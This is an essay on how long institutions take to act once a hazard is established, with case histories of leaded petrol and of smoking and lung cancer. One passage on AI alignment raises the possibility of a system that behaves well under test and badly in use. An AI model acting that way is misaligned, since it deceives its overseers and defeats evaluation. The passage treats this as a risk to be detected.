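# The delay between decisive evidence of a hazard and institutional response

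## What does it mean to say that a response came late?

Governments and other institutions often act on a hazard years or decades after people have found good evidence for it. The length of that delay matters to any plan that relies on noticing a danger and then dealing with it, including some plans for the safety of artificial intelligence. People have long complained about the delay. In July 1786 Benjamin Franklin wrote to the British physician Benjamin Vaughan about what he had learned of lead poisoning over his lifetime, and ended by remarking on "how long a useful Truth may be known, and exist" before people generally accept it and act on it.

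*Benjamin Franklin Experienced Symptoms of Lead Poisoning from Typesetting During his Apprenticeship*, from History of Information, reprints the whole letter, which describes a quick response as well as a slow one. When Franklin was a boy in Boston, people in North Carolina complained that New England rum gave them stomach pains and took away the use of their limbs. Several distilleries were found to have still-heads and coiled pipes made of lead. Physicians blamed the lead, and the Massachusetts legislature banned such equipment under severe penalties. Yet in 1724, in a London printing house, Franklin found compositors warming their lead type in front of the fire. An old workman warned him against it because two colleagues had nearly lost the use of their hands that way. A typefounder nearby dismissed the danger of the fumes and blamed slovenly workers who ate without washing. In 1767 Franklin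 read a Paris hospital's list of patients with lead colic and found that nearly all of them came from trades that worked with lead. The exceptions were stonecutters and soldiers, but a physician there explained that the stonecutters fixed iron railings with molten lead and the soldiers had ground colours for painters.

A statement that a response came late means little unless it names a starting date, a particular response and a particular harm. The response to lead was hardly late for rum in Massachusetts, but for printers and painters Franklin counted a delay of more than sixty years, which had not ended when he wrote. He could have started counting much earlier. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* traces the observation in its title to Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army, some seventeen centuries before Franklin's letter. (The paper also dates the letter to 1818, which must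 be wrong because Franklin died in 1790.)

### The stages of a delay

A delay has several parts, with different causes. Take an invented chemical: morlene, a varnish solvent that goes on sale in 1950.

*Detection* is the time until somebody notices the harm and proposes a cause. In 1955 a factory doctor reports kidney disease in eleven varnishers and argues that morlene is the cause. *Acceptance by experts* takes longer because other doctors suspect the varnishers' drinking. Most kidney specialists are convinced only in 1968, after two large studies compare varnishers with other workers who drink as much. *Decision* is the time until a body with the power to act does so. In 1980 the labour ministry sets a legal limit on morlene in workshop air. *Implementation* is the time until the rule changes conditions in the workshops. The ministry has given owners years to refit and employs few inspectors,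 so the level of morlene in varnishers' blood starts to fall only in 1990. The *effect lag* is the time from a response to the fall in harm. The kidney disease takes a decade to develop, so new cases keep rising until about 2000.

Economists who study how governments and central banks respond to a shock similarly distinguish an "inside lag", the time to recognise the shock and decide what to do, from an "outside lag", the time the chosen policy takes to affect the economy. With hazards, too, institutions can shorten detection, acceptance, decision and implementation, but they can only start the effect lag sooner, because physics or biology sets its length. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) gives asbestos as an example. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in the dust, appears so long after exposure that decades of deaths were already on their way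 before anyone could have acted to prevent them. A death toll that is still rising therefore does not prove that the latest response was slow.

Real cases are less tidy than that of morlene, because knowledge of a hazard may not reach the people who need it. *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (Grandjean, 2018) therefore includes a stage of dissemination between discovery and decision. Its example is the PFASs, a family of persistent industrial chemicals. In 1978 an industry-sponsored study of one of them, PFOA, found damage in the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes of monkeys, which pointed to harm to the immune system. The US Environmental Protection Agency received the report in 2000 but did not refer to it in its provisional health advisories of 2009. By Grandjean's account, academic research on PFASs and the immune system began only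 about ten years before he wrote, so for some thirty years most of the experts who might have accepted the evidence had never seen it.

Hazards are not detected automatically. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing analysis in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of case histories, describes how Britain handled BSE, or mad cow disease. Veterinarians identified BSE in cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied in part on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile, the government kept citing a lack of evidence, though nobody was looking for any. *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes "institutional ignorance", where somebody in society has the information but the decision-makers do not, from "societal ignorance", where nobody has it. Better communication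 can cure the first, but the second requires research. It is hard to blame a ministry for failing to act on what no one knew, but it is fair to ask whether it funded research into the question.

Acceptance by experts also seldom happens at a single moment. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* reports on a February 2021 workshop where over a hundred scientists and policy experts discussed recent disputes, including those over the weedkiller glyphosate and the plastics ingredient bisphenol A. Official assessments of the evidence in such disputes reach different conclusions, and the participants saw this divergence as a source of delay.

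### Where the clock starts and stops

Three starting points for measuring the delay are common. An *early warning* is the first plausible, reasoned claim that something is hazardous, made before there is strong proof. *Decisive evidence* is evidence strong enough to have convinced a well-informed, impartial person at the time that the hazard was real and serious. A *formal consensus* is a published judgement by a body that speaks for the experts. The endpoint can be the first binding rule, a measured decline in the hazard, or its near-elimination.

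Suppose also that the national academy of medicine declares the solvent morlene harmful in 1975, and sales have dropped to almost nothing by 2005. The same history then gives nine different delays.

| Clock starts at | First binding rule (1980) | Measured decline (1990) | Near-elimination (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning (1955) | 25 years | 35 years | 50 years |
| Decisive evidence (1968) | 12 years | 22 years | 37 years |
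| Formal consensus (1975) | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |

A ministry defending its record would put the delay at five years and a varnishers' union would put it at fifty, both using correct dates but measuring between different events. The row for decisive evidence gives the *response lag*, which is the time from decisive evidence to a stated response.

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that estimated the time from health research to its use. Few could be compared, because they measured different things between different points. Three separate groups had arrived at the 17 years in the title, but their agreement was a coincidence or close to one, because they had measured different, though overlapping, parts of the process, as *How long does biomedical research take* points out.

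A delay can be measured from an early warning, a formal consensus or decisive evidence, but each starting point has a weakness. An early warning is fairly easy to date, but many warnings prove wrong, and a sensible reader in 1955 could have dismissed eleven cases of illness among varnishers. A formal consensus has a publication date, but it comes after the experts have made up their minds, sometimes long after, and a government that is slow to convene the committee shortens its own measured delay. Decisive evidence is the fairest starting point for judging how institutions behave once a hazard is established. It is also the hardest to date, because someone who already knows the outcome must judge what people at the time could reasonably have believed.

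Measuring the delay also requires specifying the harm. For asbestos, Harremoës and colleagues put the first clear and credible warning in 1898. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a set of slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, quotes that warning, in which the British factory inspector Lucy Deane described the sharp, jagged particles seen under the microscope and the injuries that followed from breathing them. The slides date the lung disease asbestosis to 1929, lung cancer to 1954 and mesothelioma to 1959. The conclusions to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* treat asbestos as a risk with known effects and known probabilities only from 1965. A history of asbestos could plausibly measure the delay from almost any point in the 67 years between Deane's warning and 1965.

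The date chosen as the end of the delay can also mislead. A first rule may be too weak to do much, and a decline in use may be due more to a cheaper substitute than to any rule. In Grandjean's case, the US advisory level for PFOA in drinking water fell from 400 nanograms per litre in 2009 to 70 in 2016, but he estimates that protecting children's immune systems would take a level below 1. If he is right, a delay measured to 2009 would end with a response that left most of the problem in place.

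Calling a response late is a judgement that the institution should have acted sooner, and people who agree on every date can still disagree about that. Much of the disagreement is over how much proof an institution should require before it acts. The European Environment Agency sets out a scale running from "scientific suspicion of risk" through "reasonable grounds for concern" and "balance of evidence" to "beyond all reasonable doubt". Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, regulators could act on a suspicion, while manufacturers who said that a substance was safe had to show it beyond reasonable doubt. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill thought the standard should depend on how burdensome the action would be. In 1965 he considered relatively slight evidence enough to withdraw a pill for pregnant women and fair evidence enough to reduce exposure to a suspect oil at work, but he wanted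 very strong evidence before restricting what the public smoked, ate or burned for heat.

The agency's editors call the choice of standard a political decision, and they grant that too much precaution leads to the loss of inventions and lines of research. That seems right, and it limits what a response lag can show. Decisive evidence is a standard for belief, and a government might have good reason to act before it has such evidence if the possible harm is great and a substitute is cheap. It has much less excuse for a long wait afterwards, so a lag counted from decisive evidence is a cautious measure of lateness.

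### The "Late lessons" project

The largest collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, has 14 case studies and starts in 1896, when injuries from radiation were first reported. The second, published in 2013, added lead in petrol, second-hand tobacco smoke and climate change, along with newer subjects such as nanotechnology and mobile phones. According to the CHE slides, the two volumes contain 34 case studies in total.

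The editors asked every author in the first volume when the first credible scientific early warning came, what regulators and other responsible bodies did or failed to do about it and when, what costs and benefits followed, and what later decision-makers can learn. The question about costs and benefits proved the hardest, partly because most authors were technical experts, not economists. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report on the first volume, the agency also asked authors to judge each case by the "spirit of the times" and not by modern hindsight. Authors in the second volume worked from seven structuring questions, and outside experts reviewed their chapters.

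The editors report that the gap between warning and effective action ran to many years or decades, and in some cases to more than a century. These figures are long partly because the project counts from the first credible warning, the top row of the morlene table. They should not be compared with a response lag counted from decisive evidence.

Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) are what its introduction calls "false negatives", hazards for which there were early warnings but no preventive action. For the first volume, edie reports, the agency also looked for cases in which precautions had later proved unnecessary and found none strong enough to include; the second volume has a chapter on them. The collection describes in detail how delays happen, but it cannot show the usual delay for hazards in general, because it mostly leaves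 out the hazards that institutions dealt with promptly. The agency also picked authors who had already studied their cases at length and were often substantially involved in the subject, so the chapters are well informed and perhaps somewhat sympathetic to the people who gave the warnings. For the newest subjects there is no delay to measure yet, since in 2013 scientists had not settled whether mobile phones, for example, cause any harm.

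### Evidence about AI alignment

In the cases of asbestos and benzene, where no one monitored workers' health systematically for decades, the agency's editors suspected an unspoken assumption that evidence of any harm would emerge by itself and in time to correct it. Some approaches to AI safety openly rely on a similar assumption. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a problem because developers train these systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply read off what a system will do in a new situation. Evidence that alignment is hard might be a system that behaves well under test and badly in use, or a fault that returns after further training seemed to have removed it. Evidence that it is easier than feared might be training methods that keep working as systems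 become more capable. A waiting strategy is a plan to postpone costly safety measures until such evidence shows how hard alignment is or how dangerous systems are. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because measures chosen in ignorance may be the wrong ones and holding back a useful technology delays its benefits. But the strategy works only if the evidence becomes decisive while prevention is still possible and institutions respond in the time that remains, which is the lead time. If morlene had allowed a lead time of ten years, the ministry's first rule would have come two years too late, and a hazard that doubles every few months would allow a much shorter lead time.

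## Why was leaded petrol sold for decades after the first warnings?

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at the General Motors research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, in a gallon of petrol stopped "knock", the uneven burning of fuel that reduces an engine's power. Stopping knock allowed engines to use higher compression, which made cars faster and more economical. Midgley had found other additives that worked, but this one was cheap. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a penny's worth treated a gallon, and Midgley hoped to earn about $36 million a year from it.

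The US government received the first warning before leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the US Public Health Service about "a serious menace to the public health". Making the lead additive had already caused several severe cases of lead poisoning among workers, and Clark expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how the agency responded. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, and that the agency could get its data from industry. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chairman of the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that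 they had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

### The deaths at Bayway

In the autumn of 1924 Standard Oil of New Jersey started making tetraethyl lead at its Bayway plant, across the river from New York City. In the last week of October workers began to hallucinate and became violent, and some went to hospital in straitjackets. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 severely ill among the 49 workers. At least six others had already died at plants in Dayton and at Deepwater, New Jersey, but few people outside the companies had connected those deaths.

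Within weeks, New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the sale of leaded petrol. New York's ban lasted more than three years. If any binding rule counts as a response, the first came only two years after Clark's warning.

The day after the fifth man died, the US Bureau of Mines released early results from experiments on animals that had breathed exhaust, and called the danger to people in the streets "seemingly remote". General Motors had paid for the work. The contract let the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, veto anything the Bureau wanted to publish. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and not let lead dust build up in them.

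Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May Cumming brought industry, labour and medical experts together in Washington for one day. The transcript, published as the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), opens with Cumming telling the meeting that no federal law gave the agency power over such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, replied that the government would have had that power if petrol were a food, and asked for a law to grant it.

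From measurements of carbon monoxide in city air, Henderson also calculated that somebody who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead. The toxicologist Kobert had estimated that one milligram a day would almost certainly poison a person. Many painters and printers already carried lead in their bodies, so a little more could make them ill. Henderson's best-known prediction was that poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Rosner and Markowitz place these words at the conference, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* traces them to a speech of 21 April, a month earlier.

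The companies could promise to prevent more deaths like those that had prompted the Washington conference. Nobody there disputed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the men who made it, or that better factories could protect them. Robert Kehoe, a young physician from Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired in 1924, described the precautions he had introduced. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that Kehoe and the companies needed to keep the factory hazard separate from the street hazard, because safe working practices could remove the danger in factories, while the danger in the street might lead to a ban. Hamilton told the meeting that a manager could control conditions inside a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

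### What the 1926 committee found

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to study the retail sale and general use of leaded petrol, at public expense. Their findings fill the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). The committee's doctors examined 252 men, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some firms still had stocks of the fuel:

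| Group | Men | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers using ordinary petrol |
| B | 77 | Drivers using leaded petrol |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers handling ordinary petrol |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol |
| E | 61 | Factory workers exposed to heavy lead dust |

The last group was included to check that the tests could detect lead. The examiners did not know which group each man belonged to. They measured the lead in each man's faeces and counted "stippled" red blood cells, whose dark specks can be an early sign that the body is absorbing lead.

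The two groups of drivers had similar results, with stippled cells in 12 per cent of each. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol excreted more lead than those who did not, and the most exposed excreted the most. None had recognisable lead poisoning. In the dusty factories, over 90 per cent of the men had stippled cells and some were plainly ill. The committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use.

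The study was careful for seven months' work, and its authors were frank about its limits. They had examined few people, most of whom had been exposed for only about two years. They warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body caused "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and that widespread use might create conditions unlike those they had studied. They urged Congress to pay for the investigation to continue. They recorded that all their subjects were adult men but did not list this as a limit, although children later proved to be most at risk.

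The regulations that followed dealt mainly with workers. The Public Health Service proposed regular blood tests, separate ventilation and closed filling systems for the plants, and training for the men who mixed the additive into petrol. Its rules for garages and filling stations were mainly meant to protect against carbon monoxide. Only a limit on the lead content of petrol could affect exhaust, and it was set at the concentration already on sale. The factory hazard had also influenced how the committee judged the evidence. It called the extra lead in garage workers slight compared with the lead in men from the dusty factories, which was true but gave little indication of what decades of small doses would do to everybody else.

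Congress did not fund the continuing study, and Rosner and Markowitz report that Ethyl and its scientists did the later research instead. Kehoe argued that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the public need not pay to repeat such extensive work, and the industry could do it under the agency's supervision.

### Kehoe's rule

At the conference Kehoe had promised on the companies' behalf that they would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anybody could show "that an actual hazard exists". But he said that such a useful product should not go "into the discard on the basis of opinions". Nriagu, drawing on research by Alan Loeb, treats this as the rule that governed leaded petrol for the next four decades, with critics having to demonstrate harm before anyone restricted the product.

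Many public health experts found that reasonable. Haven Emerson of Columbia University, who was no friend of the industry, told the conference that officials could not justify acting until the laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive and in agreement. But a hospital director who had treated the Bayway workers wanted the fuel withheld until someone had conclusively shown that it was *not* poisonous. Taken literally, that test would have kept almost any new chemical off the market. Hamilton made the more practical suggestion of looking for a substitute. She said the British government had replaced a toxic varnish for warplanes in the middle of the First World War after only 12 deaths. The companies answered that they knew of no other additive that would do, though Midgley's own laboratory had found several.

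Nriagu's main objection to the rule is that the public bore the risk while the evidence was coming in. Ethyl would have been right to sell if exhaust proved harmless, but proof of harm would take many years, and the public would breathe the lead in the meantime. Nobody could enforce the promise to stop. The criticism seems fair, though it would have been weaker if an independent body had been looking for harm.

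Robert Kehoe did most of the research on lead. The industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, paid nearly all his salary and made him medical director of Ethyl. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, estimates that industry provided virtually all the money for lead research for about fifty years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Needleman is hardly a neutral historian, since he had studied the effects of lead on children and fought the industry over them, but Kehoe agreed with him on this point, describing the laboratory as "the only source of new information on this subject".

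Kehoe used this position to argue that lead was a natural part of the human body. He had found it in Dayton workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead. When critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated plant, he went to a village outside Mexico City, which he had chosen to represent a world without pollution, and found lead in the residents, their food and their soil. He concluded that people everywhere had always absorbed lead and that it did no harm below the level at which they fell ill. He also found lead in the villagers' crockery, which was a source of contamination because ceramic glazes often contain lead, but he did not regard this as a serious objection.

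In 1966 Kehoe was still telling a US Senate committee that there was "not the slightest evidence" that the amount of lead ordinary motorists breathed in had risen since 1937. By then leaded petrol had made up about nine-tenths of US petrol sales for more than thirty years.

### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was trying to calculate the age of the Earth from the proportions of lead isotopes in rocks, but he kept finding far too much lead in his samples. He traced the excess to his chemicals, his equipment and the air of the room. He could measure very small natural amounts of lead only after he built a laboratory with filtered air, purified water and gowned, masked staff. Other laboratories, including Kehoe's, had been unknowingly contaminating their samples with lead.

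In 1965 Patterson published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, which argued that modern people carried about a hundred times as much lead as their ancestors had before metalworking. He gathered evidence then and later from sources that industry had barely touched, including old layers of Greenland ice, ancient human remains and tuna from deep water. Kehoe had assumed that the lead levels typical of his comparison groups were natural, but he could not have detected the difference because everyone in those groups had been exposed. Patterson's evidence that typical levels were not natural undermined the claim that humans had long since adapted to them.

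Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article for the journal and recommended accepting it, partly to put Patterson's "obvious faults" on display. By Patterson's account, visitors from Ethyl offered money for research that would suit the company, and he later lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. When the National Research Council reviewed airborne lead in the early 1970s, its staff left Patterson off the committee, and a DuPont employee drafted the section on disease in adults.

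Patterson's 1965 article gave evidence of a hundredfold rise in exposure to lead, a known poison, but it did not prove that ordinary exposure made people ill. He had to argue from general principles that harm was likely. In the Senate hearings he rejected the idea of a sharp line between poisoned and healthy people and described a continuous range of effects. Later studies supported him, linking lead to worse psychological performance in children at lower and lower levels of exposure.

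### How the phase-out happened

The first big push against leaded petrol came from efforts to reduce smog. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and carmakers met the new standards with catalytic converters, devices in which precious metals turn those pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the metals and ruins them. Most new cars from the 1975 model year therefore needed unleaded petrol, and under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, large filling stations had to stock it from July 1974. Carmakers now had a reason to abandon leaded petrol, which General Motors had invented.

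In December 1973 the EPA also issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol. Bridbord and Hanson, who had the main responsibility for drafting it, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) how much they relied on scientists independent of the industry. Ethyl sued and lost in 1976. In 1985 the agency cut the permitted amount in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, effective January 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. The first federal limit came 51 years after Clark's letter, and the ban 74 years after. The first limit came only eight years after Patterson's article, though it is debatable whether evidence of exposure was already decisive evidence of harm.

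European countries mostly moved later. A 1998 treaty, the Aarhus Protocol, committed its parties to a phase-out, which Needleman and Gee date to 1998–2005. In 2002 a UN-backed partnership set out to end the use of leaded petrol worldwide. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* gives its target date as the end of 2008. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

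The benefit of reducing lead in petrol showed up in people's blood almost immediately. Joseph Annest and colleagues, in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (1983), analysed samples from nearly ten thousand Americans in a national health survey. Average blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre in four years, or 37 per cent. It fell in both sexes and across ages and races, closely following the decline in the use of lead in petrol. A survey cannot rule out every other cause, and manufacturers were also taking lead out of food cans at the time. But the match in timing made petrol the most likely explanation, and levels kept falling as the phase-out continued. Needleman gives the average for American children as 15 in 1978 and 3.6 some twenty years later.

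The removal of lead from petrol came too late for people who had already grown up with it. In *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022), Michael McFarland and colleagues combined blood surveys with records of petrol use and population figures for each year of birth. They estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children. They also estimated that the population had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, with an average loss of 5.9 points among people born between 1966 and 1970. These figures come from a model that inferred blood lead levels before 1976 from petrol use, because no national survey had measured them, and took the effect on IQ from other studies. The exact total is therefore uncertain, but the loss was clearly large.

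### Could anyone have settled the question in the 1920s?

A defender of the 1926 decision can argue that the science of the time was inadequate, and the conference provides good evidence for this. Kehoe had put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated, but both groups ended up with practically the same amount of lead in their bodies because dust from returned cans of the additive had spread through the room. He had also found lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where he believed nobody had ever sold the fuel. Joseph Aub of Harvard replied that normal people excreted none, and David Edsall, also of Harvard, thought Kehoe's measurements must be faulty. A few months later, the Public Health Service's chemists found small amounts in ten of their own laboratory staff. Kehoe was right that normal people excreted lead, but nobody could yet tell how much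 of it was natural. Tests for stippled blood cells also could not have shown that a child had lost a few points of IQ.

That argument strongly supports the committee's uncertainty in 1926 but does little to defend the forty years that followed. The tests could detect a graded rise in lead among garage workers after about two years. Public health officials could have retested the same men every few years and added children who lived on busy streets. The committee itself thought that "the exact methods now available" would make it possible to follow the effects of wider use. It is hard to know whether such a study would have found harm by 1940, since lead paint was also poisoning children and would have confused the results. But it would have given independent scientists a reason to improve their methods and check Kehoe's baseline. Instead, the check came from Patterson, who discovered the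 contamination by accident while trying to date the Earth.

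## How long did governments take to act on smoking and lung cancer?

Independent researchers published strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and the British government publicly accepted their conclusion in June 1957. Cigarette packets in Britain carried no health warning until 1971, about 14 years later. Officials who failed to act on leaded petrol could say that nobody had shown any harm, because industry paid for almost all research on lead for decades, but they did not have this excuse with smoking.

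### The evidence

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, but the medical statistician Percy Stocks pointed out that deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. *Maintaining momentum* notes that historians often credit Isaac Adler with the first formal suggestion, in 1912, that cigarettes were to blame for the disease.

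The first real tests were case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. In Germany in 1939, F. H. Müller found 3 non-smokers and 56 heavy smokers among 86 men with lung cancer, compared with 14 non-smokers and 31 heavy smokers among 86 healthy men of the same ages. Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger reported a similar pattern from Jena in 1943, but few people outside Germany read their paper.

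Two much larger studies appeared in 1950. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 51.2 per cent of 605 men with lung cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against 19.1 per cent of other hospital patients. In Britain, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals with patients who did not have cancer, each matched by sex and age group. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. These numbers are small because hardly any men of that generation had avoided tobacco. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) puts the share of British men who smoked in 1950 at 80 per cent. The amount smoked was therefore more informative. Among the men who smoked, 26 per cent of those with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a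 day, against 13.5 per cent of the others.

The interviewers usually knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer and might have questioned them harder. But they also believed that 209 other patients had the disease, because doctors had wrongly suspected it. These 209 reported much the same smoking habits as other patients without lung cancer, so biased questioning could not explain the result.

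Case-control studies depend on what sick people remember, so in 1951 Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking and recorded who later died. They enrolled 40,701 doctors and published their first results in 1954. After four and a half years, 84 of the male doctors aged 35 or over had died of lung cancer. The annual death rate per 100,000 was 7 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 men for 44 months for the American Cancer Society. Cigarette smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, according to *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015).

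*Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* gives 1954 as the year scientists came to consider the link proven. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts that in 1957 a study group including members of the main American cancer and heart organisations called it established "beyond a reasonable doubt". Britain's Medical Research Council issued its own report the same year. 1954 seems a fair date for decisive evidence and 1957 a cautious one, though one could argue for 1950 or 1959.

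### Fisher's objection and Cornfield's reply

The most eminent critic was R. A. Fisher, who had developed much of modern statistics. His 1957 letter to the *British Medical Journal*, *Cancer and Smoking*, gave two other explanations for the figures. Lungs that were already becoming cancerous might make people want to smoke, or the same genes might make people prone to both smoking and lung cancer. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, published the next year, objected that the Medical Research Council's statisticians were treating an association almost as proof of causation.

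Fisher had some evidence for his theory. Among male twins in Germany, identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins, which suggested that genes influence smoking but did not show that those genes cause cancer. Fisher also cited an odd result from the 1950 London study, in which smokers who inhaled had seemed no more likely to have lung cancer than those who did not. He thought the figures even made inhaling look protective.

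The objection was reasonable, because nobody could settle it by randomly assigning teenagers to smoke for forty years. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* suggests that the nearest substitute is a study of pairs of identical twins in which only one twin smokes. Such a study did find more lung cancer in the smoking twins, but not until 1996.

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues instead calculated how strong Fisher's hidden factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *g*. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Smokers will then appear to have *R* times the risk of non-smokers, where

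*R* = [1 + (*g* − 1)*p*₁] / [1 + (*g* − 1)*p*₀]

*R* cannot exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, however dangerous the gene, and it cannot exceed *g* either. Cornfield's group took *R* to be about 9, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. If 10 per cent of non-smokers carried it, at least 90 per cent of smokers would have to.

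Even with those shares, a gene that raised the risk tenfold would give an *R* of only 9.1/1.9, or about 4.8. *R* would reach 9 only if nobody without the gene ever got lung cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* applies a stricter version of the argument to Hammond and Horn's figure. A hidden factor that was 10.73 times as common among smokers, and that multiplied the risk by 10.73, could account for a ratio of only 5.63. Smokers would still have nearly twice the risk of non-smokers. Both numbers would have to be about 21 to explain the whole difference.

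Fisher's explanation was even harder to defend for heavy smokers. In the study of British doctors, they died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least 24 times as common among them, and no more than about 4 per cent of non-smokers could carry it. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes Cornfield's group as writing that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

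Geneticists have since found a gene of the kind Fisher had in mind. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) describes variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking behaviour and, separately, the risk of lung cancer. But among people who smoke the same amount, having two copies of a variant instead of none multiplies the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7, which is far too little to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

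Cornfield's calculation left open the possibility of a very powerful hidden cause, but anyone who believed in one had to explain why nobody had noticed it. The history of the disease also counted against Fisher, because lung cancer had become common within a few decades, after cigarettes did, and a population's genes do not change that quickly. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this was the argument that defeated his theory in the 1950s.

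Cornfield's group agreed there was more to learn about smoking, but said a rule against judging the evidence until the last possible piece was in "would be a novel one for science".

### The companies' campaign

*How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) reports the historian Robert Proctor's view that Fisher was probably naive, not dishonest. Proctor judges the cigarette executives differently because they had plenty of evidence that their product caused cancer.

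In 1953 the main American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its president, John Hill, advised them that simply denying the evidence would look self-interested. According to TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he told them to demand more science and to publicise a controversy over whether the dangers of smoking were known. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said they did not believe their products were injurious, promised to cooperate with public health officials and announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, a new body to pay for research.

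PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes the historian Allan Brandt as saying that paying for research "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed" and made the companies look like willing participants in science. Even good research funded by the committee could serve this purpose, since every new project suggested that the question was open. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the companies also paid to amplify the few scientists who were sceptical. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson stated "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo, one of the private industry papers that came out through American lawsuits in the 1990s.

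But the tobacco companies were in a weaker position than the makers of leaded petrol. The Medical Research Council and the American Cancer Society had paid for the main studies of smoking, so the companies could dispute the results but not prevent the research.

### The dates of the responses

Official bodies were slow even to tell the public what they believed. In 1956 a doctor asked the Royal College of Physicians in London for a statement on smoking. Its president refused because he thought every doctor must already know of the research and doubted that the College should advise the public. A new president took up the subject, with quiet encouragement from the government's deputy chief medical officer (Berridge 2007, *Medicine and the Public*). The College's report came out in March 1962 and sold out within days. Its proposals included limits on advertising, higher taxes, and restrictions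 on sales to children and on smoking in public places.

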